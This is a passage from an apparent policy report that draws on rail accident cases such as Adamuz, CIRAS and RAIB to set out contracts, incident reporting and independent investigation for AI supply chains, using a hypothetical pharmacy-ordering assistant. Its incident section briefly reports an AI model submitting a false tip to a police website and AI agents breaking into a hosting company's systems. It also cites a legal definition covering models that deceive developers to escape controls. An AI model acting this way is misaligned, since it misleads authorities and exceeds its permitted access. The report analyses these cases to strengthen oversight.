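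If the developer has to repair a dangerous fault overnight, a 60-day rule would leave the fault in place. In that case, the software firm should tell the chain within 1 day and send every order to a pharmacist until it has repeated the most important tests. It should run the full set of tests within 20 days.

Data access can make up for the developer's short-lived logs:

> The software firm keeps each conversation for 365 days, with the model version, the standing instructions, the tool calls and the resulting order. The chain keeps its dispensing records for the same period. Each company gives the other its records of a particular order within 2 days of a request. The chain's pharmacists can read a sample of conversations at any time.

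Keeping the records for a year allows for customers who receive three months of tablets at a time and fall ill near the end of the supply. Because these are health records, the companies must check that how long they keep them and who can see them comply with data protection law. A shared order number would let the companies match their records without exchanging customers' names.

The right to stop is worth little if using it is expensive:

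> Either company may stop automatic ordering at once if it suspects a danger to customers, and owes the other nothing for stopping in good faith. Ordering restarts when the chain's chief pharmacist has been told the cause, seen the test results, and agreed in writing.

The penalties Railtrack faced for delaying trains gave it a reason to put off repairs. The chain also needs an ordinary order form that works without the assistant, and should practise switching to it every 90 days. Both measures would also help if the developer suspended the software firm's account. The firm can ask the developer for 30 days' notice of any non-emergency suspension, but may not get it.

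Finally, the agreement should name contacts:

> Each company names a safety contact and a deputy, and someone answers their phone line at all hours. Any employee of either company may report a concern directly to the other company's contact, who replies in writing within 5 days. If the contact does not reply, the concern goes to both chief executives.

Amtrak's supervisors knew about the curve, but their concern never reached Sound Transit. Direct contact between the developer and the deployer makes it less likely that a warning will stop with one manager. The companies should call the numbers on their contact lists every 90 days, at night as well as during the day, because the lists soon go out of date as people change jobs.

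### Small deployers

An independent pharmacy with one shop cannot negotiate any of this. A large developer will offer its standard terms, and a software firm may do the same. In Australia, a small railway in that position can go to the regulator if a larger one refuses to make an agreement, but AI has no general equivalent.

For each of the six subjects in the draft, a small deployer can still write down what the supplier promises in its standard terms and look for ways to fill the gaps itself. It should also save a dated copy of the terms, because suppliers change them.

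The shop can get much of this protection without anyone else's consent. It can keep its own records, turn off automatic ordering, and choose a supplier that keeps its product on a dated model version. It can also test for unannounced changes by sending the assistant the same 60 made-up messages every week, each mentioning a dangerous symptom, with ordering switched off. If an update made the assistant miss 5% of such messages, the chance that all 60 would still pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the test would catch the change about 95% of the time. It could easily miss a much smaller change.

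Small companies can also share the drafting. *Safety Management System Modules*, guidance from Australia's rail regulator ONRSR for tourist and heritage railways, covers what to put in an agreement and how often to review it. Agreements that are unlikely to change can be reviewed less often. A pharmacists' association could write a similar template and negotiate with software firms for hundreds of pharmacies. The EU's AI Act also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms for suppliers of high-risk systems.

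If the supplier will not say which model version it uses or give notice of changes, the shop should use the assistant only to prepare orders, and have a pharmacist read each conversation before placing the order.

### Open weights and missing contracts

An integrator that downloads an open-weight model usually accepts a public licence, under which the model comes as is, with no promise of support. The developer may not know that the integrator exists. Under Article 53, developers of models with free and open-source licences do not have to supply the documentation for downstream companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

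Article 25(4) is stricter, at least on paper. It exempts free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. An integrator that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model may therefore need an agreement with a developer that has no reason to respond.

Open weights solve one problem, since a downloaded copy does not change until whoever runs it changes it. But this also means that fixes are not installed automatically. If the software firm ran its own copy, it would have to carry out the developer's part of the agreement as well as its own. It should record exactly which file it is using, name an employee to check the developer's announcements every 7 days, and decide within 30 days whether to adopt each safety fix.

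If the firm used a hosting service instead, it could make an agreement with the host. The contract should forbid the host from replacing or compressing the model without notice. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely, which can change its answers even though its name stays the same.

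## Reporting incidents across company lines

At 7.43 pm on 18 January 2026, a high-speed train run by the private company Iryo derailed near Adamuz, in southern Spain, and crossed onto the opposite track. Seconds later an oncoming train run by state-owned Renfe hit it, and 46 people died. Adif, the infrastructure manager, was responsible for the track, where a rail had probably been broken since the previous evening.

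Sáiz-Pardo (2026), in *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy due to unresolved*, summarises the report that Spain's accident investigation authority, Aitat, sent to the court in November. At 9.47 pm on 17 January, after a Renfe train had passed, the voltage fell from 2.182 to 1.540 volts in one track circuit, an electrical circuit through the rails that shows whether a train is on that stretch of line. The voltage stayed at that level until the crash. The circuit on the neighbouring track showed no similar drop, so the weather or another shared cause does not explain it.

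Forty-seven trains ran across the broken rail over about 22 hours. The fastenings held the broken ends in place at first, but each train could make the damage worse. Aitat concluded that finding the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment.

### Warnings too small to trigger an alarm

The Olive Press (2026) reported that the system was set to alert staff only when the voltage fell below 0.78 volts. An alert would have required a 64% drop, but the voltage fell by 29%. The readings went into Adif's maintenance system, but nobody reviewed them in time. Hitachi Rail GTS Spain, the company behind the signalling, said that rail breaks could be detected but that concerns about reliability had led to these settings.

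There was also evidence on three earlier trains. In January, CIAF (2026), as Aitat was then called, described notches on their wheels similar to those on the derailed train. Two of the trains belonged to Iryo and one to Renfe, and the last had passed 34 minutes before the crash. Investigators found the notches only after the crash.

Some Renfe trains also had vibration sensors. Bustos (2026), in *Spanish Transport Minister and Adif's President share key data on the Adamuz*, reports that these had recorded steadily increasing sideways movement, though not enough to reach the first alert level. Nobody had yet established whether the vibrations came from the place where the rail broke.

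If they did, Adif had an odd voltage reading and Renfe had odd vibration readings, but neither company's data was unusual enough to trigger its alarm. Someone who saw both might have sent a track worker to look. This is a guess about one accident, but it is a good reason for companies to share weak warning signs as well as accident reports.

The signalling reacted quickly to a fault it was set up to detect. According to a March note from CIAF (2026), the derailed carriages probably hit a set of points at 37 seconds past 7.43. One second later, a signal turned red and the Renfe train's emergency brake came on. But the train's recorder stopped six seconds after that, presumably when the trains collided.

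Equipment finds fewer than half of the broken rails on Spain's high-speed lines. Of the 44 found since 2017, track circuits detected 18, track workers 17 and drivers nine. In the four months before the crash, drivers had logged four incidents on this section, none of them a broken rail: displaced ballast, a collision with an animal, a part falling from a train, and a problem with the equipment that collects current from the overhead wire.

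The drivers' union had also written to Adif in August 2025 about "severe wear and tear", according to The Independent's *Spanish rail operator was warned of 'severe wear and tear' on tracks*. An engineer cannot identify which weld to inspect from a general complaint, but it is a reason to examine unusual readings more closely.

### What Adif disputes and the court must decide

Adif's president, Pedro Marco, says the police misread the voltage data. In Ara's *The president of Adif casts doubt on the Civil Guard's report on* (2026), he argues that the circuit exists to locate trains and that no current system detects a broken rail in real time. Adif accepts that the track had defects in its level but says they were within safety limits and needed no action (RTVE's *ADIF defiende que las alteraciones de la vía detectadas en el accidente* (2026)).

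According to Alba's *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992 que su sistema* (2026), the Civil Guard, the police force investigating the crash, says Adif had known since 1992 that the system could not detect breaks like this one. Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara* (2026) reported that a written warning in 2024 had called the risk of missing broken rails "catastrophic".

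Marco may be right about what the circuit was for, but that does not answer the criticism. If Adif knew that its equipment missed many breaks, it needed reports from drivers and track workers even more.

The court has yet to decide what caused the crash and whether anyone is criminally responsible. According to an expert report, the most probable cause is a combination of a badly made weld, ground settlement and dynamic effects (RTVE's *Los peritos apuntan a la rotura de la soldadura como principal causa* (2026)). In June the judge added the drivers' earlier warnings to the case (Europa Press' *La jueza incluye en la causa de Adamuz (Córdoba) las advertencias de* (2026)). Adif's technicians plan to examine some of the wrecked carriages on 14 December (Europa Press' *Adif prevé realizar el día 14 la inspección ocular a los coches* (2026)).

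In early November, Aitat issued a first recommendation, on detecting broken rails between trains, without waiting for a verdict or its own final report, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una "rotura* (2026).

### How Britain pools its reports

In Britain, Network Rail, train operators and other railway companies record accidents, equipment failures and near misses in a national database, the Safety Management Intelligence System, run by RSSB, the industry's shared standards body. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a train passing a red signal and stopping short of another train.

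Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they give analysts more data. Because they vary in importance, the rail industry scores each incident in which a train passes a red signal from 0 to 28, according to how easily it could have led to an accident and how bad that accident could have been. A score of 20 or more marks a potentially severe event. Scores help only if somebody acts on them. The Ladbroke Grove crash happened even though eight earlier incidents had been recorded at the same signal.

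Pooling makes it easier to see a pattern. Suppose that ten pharmacy chains use the same assistant, and each normally finds one wrong-strength order a week. After an update, each finds two. Any one chain would see two or more in about 26% of ordinary weeks, so none of them has much reason to worry. But the ten together have found 20 when they expected ten, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about 0.3% of weeks. (Both figures assume that errors occur independently.)

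A database contains only what companies choose, or remember, to enter. Staff who fear trouble at work can instead use CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for transport workers. Researchers at the University of Strathclyde and the operator ScotRail started it in the 1990s, and it became national after Ladbroke Grove. It works as follows:

1. A worker contacts CIRAS, whose staff ask for the details.
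2. CIRAS writes a report that leaves out anything that could identify the worker.
3. It sends the report to the company that can deal with the problem, which may not be the worker's employer.
4. The company replies, and CIRAS passes the answer back to the worker.

Step 3 is particularly useful on a divided railway, because a driver can raise a concern about another company's track without going through two sets of managers. An AI equivalent would let a pharmacist report a worry about the assistant to the software firm, or an engineer at the developer warn about a customer's product. CIRAS is too slow for emergencies, and it depends on member companies taking the reports seriously.

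Elvik, who reviewed the research on transport deregulation, warned that a rise in reported incidents may show that people are taking more care to report, not that danger has increased. If near-miss reports from a pharmacy chain triple after staff training, while the number of customers harmed stays the same, the training has probably worked. A manager whose bonus depends on fewer reports will still treat the increase as a failure and may discourage staff from reporting.

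AI has nothing like the railway's database. The public AI Incident Database collects cases largely from news coverage, which tends to report chatbot scandals but miss occasional errors such as a wrong dose.

### AI reporting duties by role

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
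- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because an AI's mistake often reaches the patient through a pharmacist or doctor. An assistant that orders the wrong strength of a drug can therefore cause a serious incident even though a person handed over the tablets.

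When a deployer of a high-risk system identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission took "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

Under Article 73, the provider of the high-risk system must report the incident to the national authority as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines only set the latest time for reporting. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

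Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for developers that have signed its safety chapter. After the first report, they send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

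California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for what it calls a "critical safety incident." The term covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What starts the clock | In force |
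|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Immediately | The deployer identifies a serious incident | With the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware | Same, in practice |
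| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Not specified | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed the safety chapter | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary; supports Article 55 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | January 2026 |
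| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office | 1 January 2027 |

The pharmacy assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Articles 26 and 73 would not apply. If a customer became seriously ill after taking the wrong tablets, the developer might have to report under Article 55, but only if its model had systemic risk. The two companies nearest to the harm might have no reporting duty under AI law. Pharmacy rules may require a report, but a form for dispensing errors may have no field for the model version.

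### When each clock starts

Nearly every deadline in the table runs from the moment when somebody becomes aware of something. In a chain of companies, awareness arrives at different times. Suppose that the assistant were high-risk and that its model had systemic risk, and that a customer went to hospital after taking the wrong tablets:

| Day | Event | Latest date for a 15-day report |
|---|---|---|
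| 0 | The customer goes to hospital | None yet |
| 2 | A doctor tells the chain | Day 17, if the chain's knowledge counts under Article 73 |
| 3 | The chain tells the software firm | Day 18, if only the firm's knowledge counts |
| 7 | The firm suspects the model and tells the developer | Day 22, if a warning makes the developer "aware" |
| 11 | The developer confirms that its model was involved | Day 26, if awareness requires confirmation |

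The developer's report could therefore arrive nearly four weeks after the customer fell ill, even if every company met its deadline. The words "where applicable" in Article 73 make it unclear whether the software firm's deadline runs from when the chain learns of the incident. They may refer only to a deployer that reports because it could not reach the provider.

The companies can avoid this argument by agreeing on a stricter deadline of their own. Once any of them reasonably suspects harm, each should pass the warning on within 24 hours. Nobody should wait for proof of the cause, because the chain sees the harm but the developer may hold the only evidence of what caused it. If the suspicion is wrong, the companies will have lost a few hours' work.

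If a contract or law starts the reporting deadline only when a company discovers a problem, a company that never looks for problems never has a deadline to meet. Contracts can partly fix this by requiring regular checks, such as a weekly review of every order that pharmacists corrected.

### Two incidents involving Claude

During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

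Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the strike, but months later the developer still could not say whether its model had been involved. A reporting duty that starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement might never start in such a case. Military secrecy makes this example extreme, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. But an ordinary integrator can also keep its customers' work confidential from the developer, often for good reasons.

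Delays also occur when one company both develops and runs the model. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, run by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites. The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

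Anthropic had trained the model, was running it and could read its own records. No contract or trade secret separated the people who could see the problem from those who could fix it, but Anthropic still took two months to notice it. Sharing information between companies would not have helped during that time, because nobody had noticed anything to share. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which at least removes the hazard while the company improves detection.

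A 72-hour deadline that ran from discovery would also have made little difference. The false tip probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident too, since it injured nobody and created no obvious catastrophic risk. It was still a valuable near miss. The police could have reported it in July if the message had included an address for complaints and a notice that an AI agent sent it.

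### Access to the logs

Once somebody raises an alarm, the companies need to reconstruct what happened. For the pharmacy assistant, the evidence is in several places:

- The developer has the model version and perhaps the text it received and produced, if it has not yet deleted them.
- The software firm has the standing instructions, the conversation and the record of each tool call.
- The chain has the order, the pharmacist's corrections and the dispensing record.
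- The customer or the doctor knows what happened afterwards.

Some developers let business customers choose not to have conversations stored. This protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the developer with nothing to examine, so the investigation depends on the software firm's copy. A saved conversation is also of limited use if the developer has retired the model version that produced it. The firm should ask the developer to keep that version available for tests until the investigation ends.

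The Adamuz investigators found a good way to share evidence among companies with conflicting interests. On 5 March they extracted data from the trains' recorders in front of a court official and police officers. Staff from Iryo, Renfe, Hitachi and other firms took part. The investigators made three copies, gave two to the police and kept one. Four days later, technicians from several of the companies helped analyse the data. After that, no company could quietly change the record or claim not to have seen it.

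AI companies could do much the same without meeting in person. Each would export its records to a file and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The companies would immediately exchange these codes and give copies of the files to an independent party. They could settle later who may read which parts.

On the night of 22 January, Adif removed pieces of track at Adamuz, some with welds, and took them to its base without the judge's express permission (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Adamuz rail crash judge does not trust Adif*). Adif said it had moved them to protect them from the weather and heavy machinery, and had run only non-destructive tests. Marco maintains that Adif had authorisation. The judge now lets Adif's technicians look at, photograph and film the Iryo wreckage under police supervision, but not alter anything.

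An AI developer could do similar damage with good intentions by correcting the model and deleting the faulty version. Under Article 73, providers must tell the authorities before they alter a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Stopping the harm comes first, but the chain can switch off automatic ordering without destroying evidence. The companies should save the old version before anyone repairs the model. Evidence is also easier to share when the purpose is to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame.

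### Who should send the report

A law or contract could require the deployer, the developer, or both to report incidents. It could also require every report to go to a single independent office that takes reports from all the companies and matches them.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Effect on privacy and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer reports | It is closest to the harm | It may not know which model or version it is using | Health records stay close to home, but the developer may learn nothing |
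| Developer reports | It can compare many products | It often cannot see the harm | It may collect patients' data and its customers' business secrets |
| Both report | One can reveal what the other leaves out | Double counting, and two partial accounts | More copies of sensitive records |
| One shared desk | It can match reports that look minor separately | It needs staff, money and everyone's trust | It can see both sides' secrets without passing them on |

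Requiring only deployers to report incidents would cost little, and Article 26 of the EU's AI Act includes a version of this rule. But thousands of small deployers would each send a few reports, and many would describe the same fault differently. Requiring only developers to report would produce fewer, more expert reports, but developers would depend on their customers to tell them about harm, and some of those customers compete with them. A software firm might hesitate to send a rival the instructions and test results that make its product good.

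Separate reporting duties for the developer and the deployer work better if both reports carry the same incident number. Otherwise a regulator could count one sick customer twice, or miss that a "dispensing error" in one report and a "model regression" in the other are the same event.

The shared desk is the best design for near misses, which are numerous and often mean little until somebody compares them. RSSB already does something similar for railways, and CIRAS, as an intermediary, passes on warnings without revealing who gave them. A desk could tell the developer that four unnamed customers had seen wrong strengths since the update. It could also tell a pharmacy chain that the fault lay in the model, without disclosing how the developer had trained it.

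The company that first suspects serious harm should phone the others directly, without waiting for the desk, and send the desk a short notice the same day. The desk would issue the number and forward the notice to any authority the law requires. Each company would then add what it knows about the incident.

Much of the conflict with privacy disappears if the software firm can reproduce the fault with an invented patient's record. The developer needs to know that the record listed two strengths and the model picked the old one, but not whose record it was. If an invented record does not trigger the fault, one of the developer's engineers could read the real one at the software firm's office, subject to data protection law, without taking a copy. The law already gives trade secrets some protection. The AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, and California exempts reports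 of critical safety incidents from its public records law.

### A wrong-strength tablet, hour by hour

Suppose the software firm moves the assistant to a new model version at 9 am on a Monday. The tests before launch missed one fault. When a customer's record lists both an old and a current strength of a heart tablet, the new version sometimes orders the old strength.

The assistant places 4,000 orders a day, and one in 200 is now wrong in this way. Pharmacists catch 12 of the 20 wrong orders each day. The other eight reach customers, or one every three hours if orders are spread evenly.

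| Hours after the change | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software firm | Switches to the new version |
| 5 | Pharmacist | Corrects a wrong strength and reports it as a near miss, with the order number |
| 6 | Chain | Finds two similar corrections at other shops |
| 7 | Chain | Switches off automatic ordering and phones the software firm |
| 8 | Software firm | Saves the conversations, instructions, tool calls and version number |
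| 9 | Software firm | Repeats the three orders on both versions; only the new one fails |
| 10 | Software firm | Phones the developer and sends an invented record that triggers the fault |
| 12 | Chain | Checks every order since the change and calls customers who have the wrong tablets |
| 14 | Developer | Reproduces the fault and warns other customers whose products handle medicines |
| 24 | All three | Send their parts of the report to the shared desk under one number |
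| 30 | Software firm and chain | Return to the old version; ordering restarts when the chief pharmacist agrees |

Because the chain stopped ordering after seven hours, about six orders were wrong and two or three reached customers. If the pharmacist had corrected the order without reporting it, the first sign of the problem might have been a customer in hospital on day nine. By then 72 customers would have had the wrong tablets.

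The step at hour 6 is the easiest to miss. Suppose the chain's pharmacists normally correct 80 orders a day for various reasons. Twelve more would hardly stand out, because the total can vary by about nine from day to day. But if they normally correct only two wrong strengths a day, three in six hours is unusual. The chain therefore has to sort corrections by type and set the alarm to go off when any one type changes, as well as when the total is high. Adif's voltage alarm had a similar problem, because a sudden and lasting drop did not trigger it while the reading stayed above 0.78 volts.

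A more sensitive alarm will produce more false ones, which is why Adif's supplier mentioned reliability. How sensitive to make it should depend on how much disruption a false alarm causes. For the pharmacy, a false alarm might take up only half an hour of somebody's time to look at three orders. Stopping high-speed trains for every flicker in the voltage would cause much more disruption, but sending a track worker to check a drop that lasted all night would not.

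The timetable also relies on people answering the phone. If the developer offers only a web form, the software firm should submit it and go back to the old version without waiting for a reply, since it does not need the developer's permission to stop using a model.

### Signs of poor reporting

If a company hears about its incidents mainly from journalists, hospitals or the police, its own monitoring is missing them. Companies can check for this by recording who first noticed each problem and counting the cases outsiders found, much as Adif's figures separate the problems detected by circuits from those noticed by people.

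Every report should record when each company first suspected the problem, when it told the next company and when it received a reply. A long gap between two companies' times shows where warnings are delayed. If companies in the chain usually pass a warning on in two hours but the software firm takes nine days, the firm probably has nobody whose job is to read warnings.

It is a bad sign if staff report no near misses for a product with thousands of orders a day. Either they do not know how to report them, or they expect trouble if they do. The deliberately wrong orders that test the pharmacists' review can also show how many pharmacists report an error as well as correct it.

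Finally, even prompt reports may change nothing. For each report, a named person should decide whether to change the product, watch for more cases or do nothing, and give the reason. A reporter who never hears back will probably stop reporting, which is why CIRAS passes the company's answer back to the worker who raised the concern.

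## Investigating accidents and settling who pays

After a serious accident, investigators want to know why it happened, injured people want compensation, and prosecutors may want a conviction. These aims conflict because people who fear a lawsuit or prosecution say less. Since 2005, Britain has had a body whose only job is to find out why rail accidents happen.

### An investigator that cannot assign blame

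The Railway Inspectorate used to regulate safety and investigate accidents. Before the railway was split, it published about eight accident reports a year. Afterwards, according to the OECD report, it investigated fewer accidents in public. The industry held its own inquiries instead and mostly kept the results to itself. The Inspectorate published fewer reports even though more companies needed to learn from each accident.

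After Ladbroke Grove, Lord Cullen recommended a separate rail accident investigator, modelled on those Britain already had for air and marine accidents. It started work in October 2005 as the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). RAIB investigates to improve safety but "never for the purpose of apportioning blame" (RAIB, *Rail Accident Investigation Branch celebrates tenth anniversary*, 2015). The transport ministry houses it for administrative purposes, but it is independent of the whole rail industry (Rail Engineer, *Investigating accidents*) and of the safety regulator.

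Inspectors from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) can enter premises, take evidence and require witnesses to answer questions. The law forbids them to determine blame or liability, but they may report a cause even if readers will infer blame from it. Their reports end with recommendations, which companies have to consider but which RAIB cannot enforce.

The main reason to separate the investigator from the regulator is that the regulator may have contributed to the accident. At Ladbroke Grove, for example, the inspectorate would have been a poor judge of its own failure to press the companies. Witnesses may also speak more freely to someone who cannot prosecute them.

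The inspectorate argued for some years that a single body could turn an investigation's findings into new rules more quickly. Separation also costs money, because a small investigating body must keep enough staff to handle a major accident that may not happen for years. As with the other changes to railway regulation, accident figures cannot show which arrangement is safer.

RAIB can warn the industry before it finishes an investigation, so the objection about speed is weaker than it looks. In its first 20 years it issued 52 pieces of urgent safety advice and 427 reports containing 1,891 recommendations, according to RAIB's *Two decades of improving railway safety* (2025). Those figures don't show how many accidents it prevented.

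### How it works beside the courts

A no-blame investigation gives nobody immunity. The police can investigate crimes at the same time, and the regulator can prosecute companies under safety law. RAIB shares physical evidence with them but normally withholds witness statements unless a court orders their release. Prosecutors can still prove the same facts with other evidence, so a cautious employee may say little to investigators.

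A tram accident in south London shows how the two processes can run side by side. On 9 November 2016, a tram took a sharp curve at Sandilands much too fast and overturned, killing seven passengers. Transport for London was responsible for the track and the trams, and a separate company, Tram Operations Limited, employed the driver.

RAIB published its report 13 months later. It found that the driver had probably lost awareness of where he was, but also that the companies had failed to understand how dangerous the curve was. It also recommended a body through which tram companies could work together on safety. The industry set up the Light Rail Safety and Standards Board in 2019, and ORR's *Who we work with* now lists it among the regulator's partners.

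The criminal cases ended in the summer of 2023, when a jury acquitted the driver and a judge fined Transport for London £10 million and the operating company £4 million. If the industry had waited for the courts to establish what happened, it would have lost more than five years.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

No country seems to have a permanent, independent body that investigates AI accidents of every kind without assigning blame. Some existing investigators can take cases in their own fields. America's NTSB has examined crashes involving partly automated cars. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body looks into risks to patients without blaming individuals, and might investigate a pattern of patients getting the wrong tablets. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) shows that it has begun to take part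 in the debate about AI.

The EU requires every member state to have an independent rail accident investigator, but its AI Act leaves most investigations to the companies. After an incident, the provider must investigate its own AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that no specific rule requires the provider to report what it finds.

This gap became more obvious in 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, describes what followed. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation. Voluntary investigations produced some useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. GovAI recommends independent investigations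 of serious incidents and near misses, and a trial of legal protection for developers that report early.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for an independent AI investigation agency in March 2024, before these incidents. Aviation is the usual model for such an agency. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

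The most detailed proposal is probably Senator Ed Markey's bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint five members, subject to Senate approval, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and examine near misses. It would work separately from enforcement and would not assign fault or liability.

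Markey's board would examine attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it would not investigate a pharmacy that gave out the wrong tablets. It would also look for weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which few company investigations can do. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

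Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has drafted an investigation procedure for Utah's AI office (StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and inadequate routes to compensation.

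*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Markey's. A single government agency would both investigate incidents that threaten national security and have the power to order every relevant AI provider to change its safety procedures. This would be faster, which matters if several models share the same weakness. But engineers would be talking to the agency that could impose expensive changes on their employer. RAIB's urgent advice suggests a better compromise, in which the investigator warns everyone at once and the regulator decides what to order.

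Any investigator would also need evidence from several companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. No single company holds all of this evidence for the pharmacy assistant, so an investigator without the power to demand it would need all three companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### Payments for late trains

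Most railway failures delay trains without hurting anyone. Since privatisation, British track and train companies have compensated each other for these delays under contract terms now known as Schedule 8. Network Rail's staff find the cause of each delay above a threshold, usually three minutes, and attribute it to one of the companies. If one operator's broken train holds up another operator's train, the first operator pays Network Rail and Network Rail pays the second. The contracts set benchmarks for lateness and fix the payment rates in advance, based largely on the fare revenue lost when trains are late, so the companies don't have to sue each other.

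The companies argue about what caused delays. In 2021 the British government's *Williams-Shapps Plan for Rail* complained that the industry employed almost 400 people full-time to decide who was responsible for delays. It cited a dispute about whether a pheasant is a small bird or a large one. The operator is responsible for the delay if a train hits a small bird, and Network Rail is responsible if it hits a large one. But this work also gives the railway unusually good records of why trains run late.

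These payments could improve or worsen safety. Suppose a cracked rail needs a speed limit that delays each of 50 daily trains by four minutes, and Network Rail pays £40 per minute of delay (these figures are invented). The speed limit costs Network Rail £8,000 a day. A £20,000 repair would pay for itself in two and a half days, so the payments encourage a quick repair. But they also give Network Rail a reason not to impose the speed limit.

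Researchers cannot use accident totals to separate these effects from those of the other reforms. The OECD report found no sign that restructured railways had adopted laxer standards when deciding which safety measures to pay for. It adds that private operators have a reason to prevent accidents because accidents are expensive for them too.

Pressure to avoid delays can be dangerous even when companies don't pay each other for them. In April 2005 a Japanese commuter train running about a minute and a half late took a curve at Amagasaki far too fast, and 107 people died. Investigators thought the driver was probably distracted by worry about the humiliating retraining that the company, JR West, gave drivers who made mistakes.

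Some AI developers give customers credits when a hosted model is unavailable. If a developer owes a credit for every hour offline, it has a small reason to leave a model running while engineers investigate a suspected fault. The right to stop a model in good faith without paying should therefore cover these credits. The companies can settle the cause of the outage after the danger is over.

### The axle at Viareggio

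Accidents are harder to investigate and settle when the failed part belonged to neither the track company nor the train operator. On 29 June 2009 an axle broke on a tank wagon passing through Viareggio, Italy. The wagon derailed and spilled liquefied petroleum gas, which caught fire in the streets beside the station and killed 32 people.

An Italian company ran the train, but the wagon belonged to the Austrian arm of GATX, a leasing group. A German workshop had overhauled the axle a few months earlier without finding its fatigue crack, and an Italian workshop had then fitted the axle to the wagon. The driver could not have seen the crack, and the operator relied on work that others had done in another country.

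Italian courts convicted managers from the leasing group, the workshops and the state railway group. In January 2024, more than 14 years after the fire, the country's highest court upheld most of the convictions but sent the case back to a lower court to recalculate sentences.

The EU had decided in 2008 that each rail vehicle must have a named "entity in charge of maintenance". After Viareggio, a 2011 regulation required the entities that looked after freight wagons to be certified, and a 2019 regulation extended certification to other vehicles. The entity may send the work to a workshop, but it remains responsible for deciding what maintenance the vehicle needs, withdrawing the vehicle from service on time and checking that the work was done properly.

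A similar arrangement could work for an AI product. Suppose the pharmacy's software firm buys a database of drug names from a fourth company, and the contract does not say who installs corrections. Naming the software firm as the maintainer of the whole assistant would make it responsible for installing them. The firm would have to know which version of every component was running, and take the assistant out of service if any component was out of date.

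### The wheel in the Gotthard tunnel

Certification doesn't settle who pays for an accident. On 10 August 2023, a freight train derailed in the Gotthard Base Tunnel, under the Swiss Alps, after a wagon wheel broke. Swiss investigators traced the break to fatigue cracks in the wheel. Nobody was injured, but the derailment wrecked several kilometres of track. Repairs and lost business cost about 150 million francs, and the tunnel did not fully reopen until September 2024.

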